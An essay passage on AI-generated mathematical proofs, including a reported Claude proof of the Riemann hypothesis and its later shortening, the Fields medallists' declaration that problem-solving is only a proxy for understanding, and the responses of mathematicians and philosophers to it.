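Some of the difficulty came from the presentation. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, then said he had been joking and the real figure was 60,000. He also admitted that he had let the Lean proof grow because he found the big number funny, and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. Most of it was indeed unnecessary, since five days after the release Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.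 Reading it at one line a second would take about 21 hours. The length of a machine's first proof is evidently a poor measure of how hard its ideas are.

Mathematicians have also worked out the overall plan. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into 14 components. One hard estimate shows that a certain sum over prime numbers cannot grow too large, and fairly familiar methods then lead from it to the hypothesis. Most of what is hard to understand is in the estimate. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to 13 further statements that it doesn't prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation, but it also omits the proof of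 an arithmetic bound it depends on.

All this happened in about two weeks, a very short time for a major proof. It is too early to conclude that the missing part is beyond human ability, and the steady progress so far suggests that it isn't.

The episode also reverses the order that Vinge's claim suggests. Most number theorists had long believed the Riemann hypothesis, and Aaronson noted that his own prediction had been right. They had predicted the outcome but not the proof, much as a chess spectator can predict the winner but not the moves. They could then check the result almost at once, but they understood it only later, if at all.

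### A proxy for understanding

On 11 September 2026, before most of these results appeared, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint declaration (reproduced in full in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). The signatories accepted that AI could now solve major problems in many fields, but they described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. They argued that famous problems had been useful landmarks because solving one required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing, simplifying and turning into textbooks. If companies produce solutions for their own sake and rush to announce them, a solution no longer guarantees that anyone has learned anything.

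Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but expected the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argued that mathematicians have previously changed their view of what counts as understanding. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which humans produced over several decades, takes up thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. He thought a community of mathematicians might have to interpret what an AI produces, and that this wasn't necessarily a bad thing.

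The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further than the medallists in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, so the Lean code doesn't count as one. Whether or not mathematicians want to use the word that way, the hypothesis follows from the axioms, and anyone can safely rely on it.

Whether people understand a result depends partly on whether anyone works to make it understandable. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that researchers had begun to use Lean as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form that others could follow. McBurnett quotes a lecture in which Terence Tao, one of the 25 signatories, called for less emphasis on being first and more on digesting proofs, until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number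 theorist who writes as Persiflage (2026) gave students similar advice, and thought that those who wanted understanding had a lot to look forward to.

Even if humans could understand every result, they may not have time to read most of them. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was one of 372 results that OpenAI released on a single day. Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the proofs had been understood by any human yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for as long as he had known her. When she started reading the proof, she told him that it felt like the work of someone on psychedelics. If it takes four experts six months to digest each result, they would need 186 years to get through all 372.
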